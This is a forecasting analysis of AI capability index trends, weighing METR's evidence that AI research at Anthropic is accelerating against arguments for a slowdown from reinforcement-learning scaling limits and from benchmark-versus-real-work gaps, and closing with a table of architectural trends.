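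A coordinated slowdown could have a larger effect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Donald Trump and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Amodei made his appeal while METR was examining Anthropic's rate of progress, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

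### The case for faster progress

That examination provides the strongest evidence that 14 points a year may be too low. METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but considered that share very uncertain.

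Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Some of the acceleration in Anthropic's scores was probably Anthropic catching up with the record. Epoch AI's scores for Anthropic's public models rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 22 a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In the second period, Anthropic went from 3 points behind the record to holding it. The record itself rose by only about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and Fable 5. However, METR's estimate includes unreleased models, so the public record may not yet show the full change.

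In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi takes METR's findings as a sign that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human researchers. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Phil Trammell argued in a July report for Epoch AI that even with full automation, progress could still depend on how well millions of automated researchers can divide their work and combine the results.

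Another recent forecast was too low. Using data up to April 2026, researchers' median forecast was that models' time horizon without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimated Astra's time horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, although the model had nearly saturated their tests.

### The case for slower progress

The philosopher Toby Ord is among those who expect progress to slow. One argument is that reinforcement learning started from a very small base. If it takes up 1 per cent of a training budget, a developer can increase it 50-fold while raising the total budget by only half. Once it makes up most of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. Reflection already used about 1.7 times as much processor time for reinforcement learning as for pretraining its Beam model, so at least one developer has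 little of this easy growth left. The ECI shows no slowdown up to September 2026, but a later slowdown would still fit the argument.

A separate objection is that benchmark trends overstate progress in real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of internal tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

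Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's testers start without knowledge of the project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold. But a fixed difference in human speed cannot explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

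Naam also mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. By the same rule, a 19-point rise by the end of 2027 would make the benchmark horizon about 14 times as long. Naam's data give a good reason not to apply that multiple to ordinary office or research work.

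For the ECI itself, the best central estimate is still a rise of 14 points a year. The evidence for acceleration comes mainly from one company, and the expected slowdown has not appeared in the scores. A new record near 170 around the start of 2027 would fit this rate. If Astra's 166 were still the record then, it would be at the bottom edge of Epoch AI's interval, and a lower rate would become more plausible.

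### What architectural trends add

Models can improve quickly while their architecture stays the same. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points higher on the ECI than DeepSeek V3, released a month earlier, because of more training on the same architecture. Moonshot's score rose from 140.6 with Kimi K2 in July 2025 to 151.0 with K2.6 in April 2026, or about 13 points a year, on essentially the same text architecture. Conversely, MiniMax changed most of its attention layers between M2.7 and M3, but its score rose by less than 2 points, well within the margin of error.

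Architectural trends are more useful for forecasting what a developer can afford to train and which tasks a model can attempt.

| Trend | What it adds to a forecast | Where it adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse experts | Larger models for the same computation per token | The active share has stopped falling, so there is no continuing gain to project |
| Cheaper attention | Longer attempts in training and use | Tests with short questions and answers |
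| Lower precision | More training per chip as developers move to 4 bits | Most of the period after that move |
| Drafting several tokens | Faster answers and faster practice runs in training | Accuracy on tests without a time limit |
| Long context | Tasks with up to about a million tokens of material | Whether the model uses all of it correctly |
| Image input | Work with screenshots, charts and scans | Text-only tests |
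| Tool use | Tasks that require actions in other software | Comparisons that change the harness along with the model |
| Adjustable reasoning | Higher scores for customers who pay for more computation | Comparisons at unequal effort |

Forecasters should not add any of these gains to the 14 points a year. The models behind that rate already had sparse experts, longer contexts and reasoning, so their scores include whatever these features contributed. Adjusting the rate makes sense only if a contribution is about to change. For example, the contribution from lower precision will change once developers do most of their training in 4 bits.
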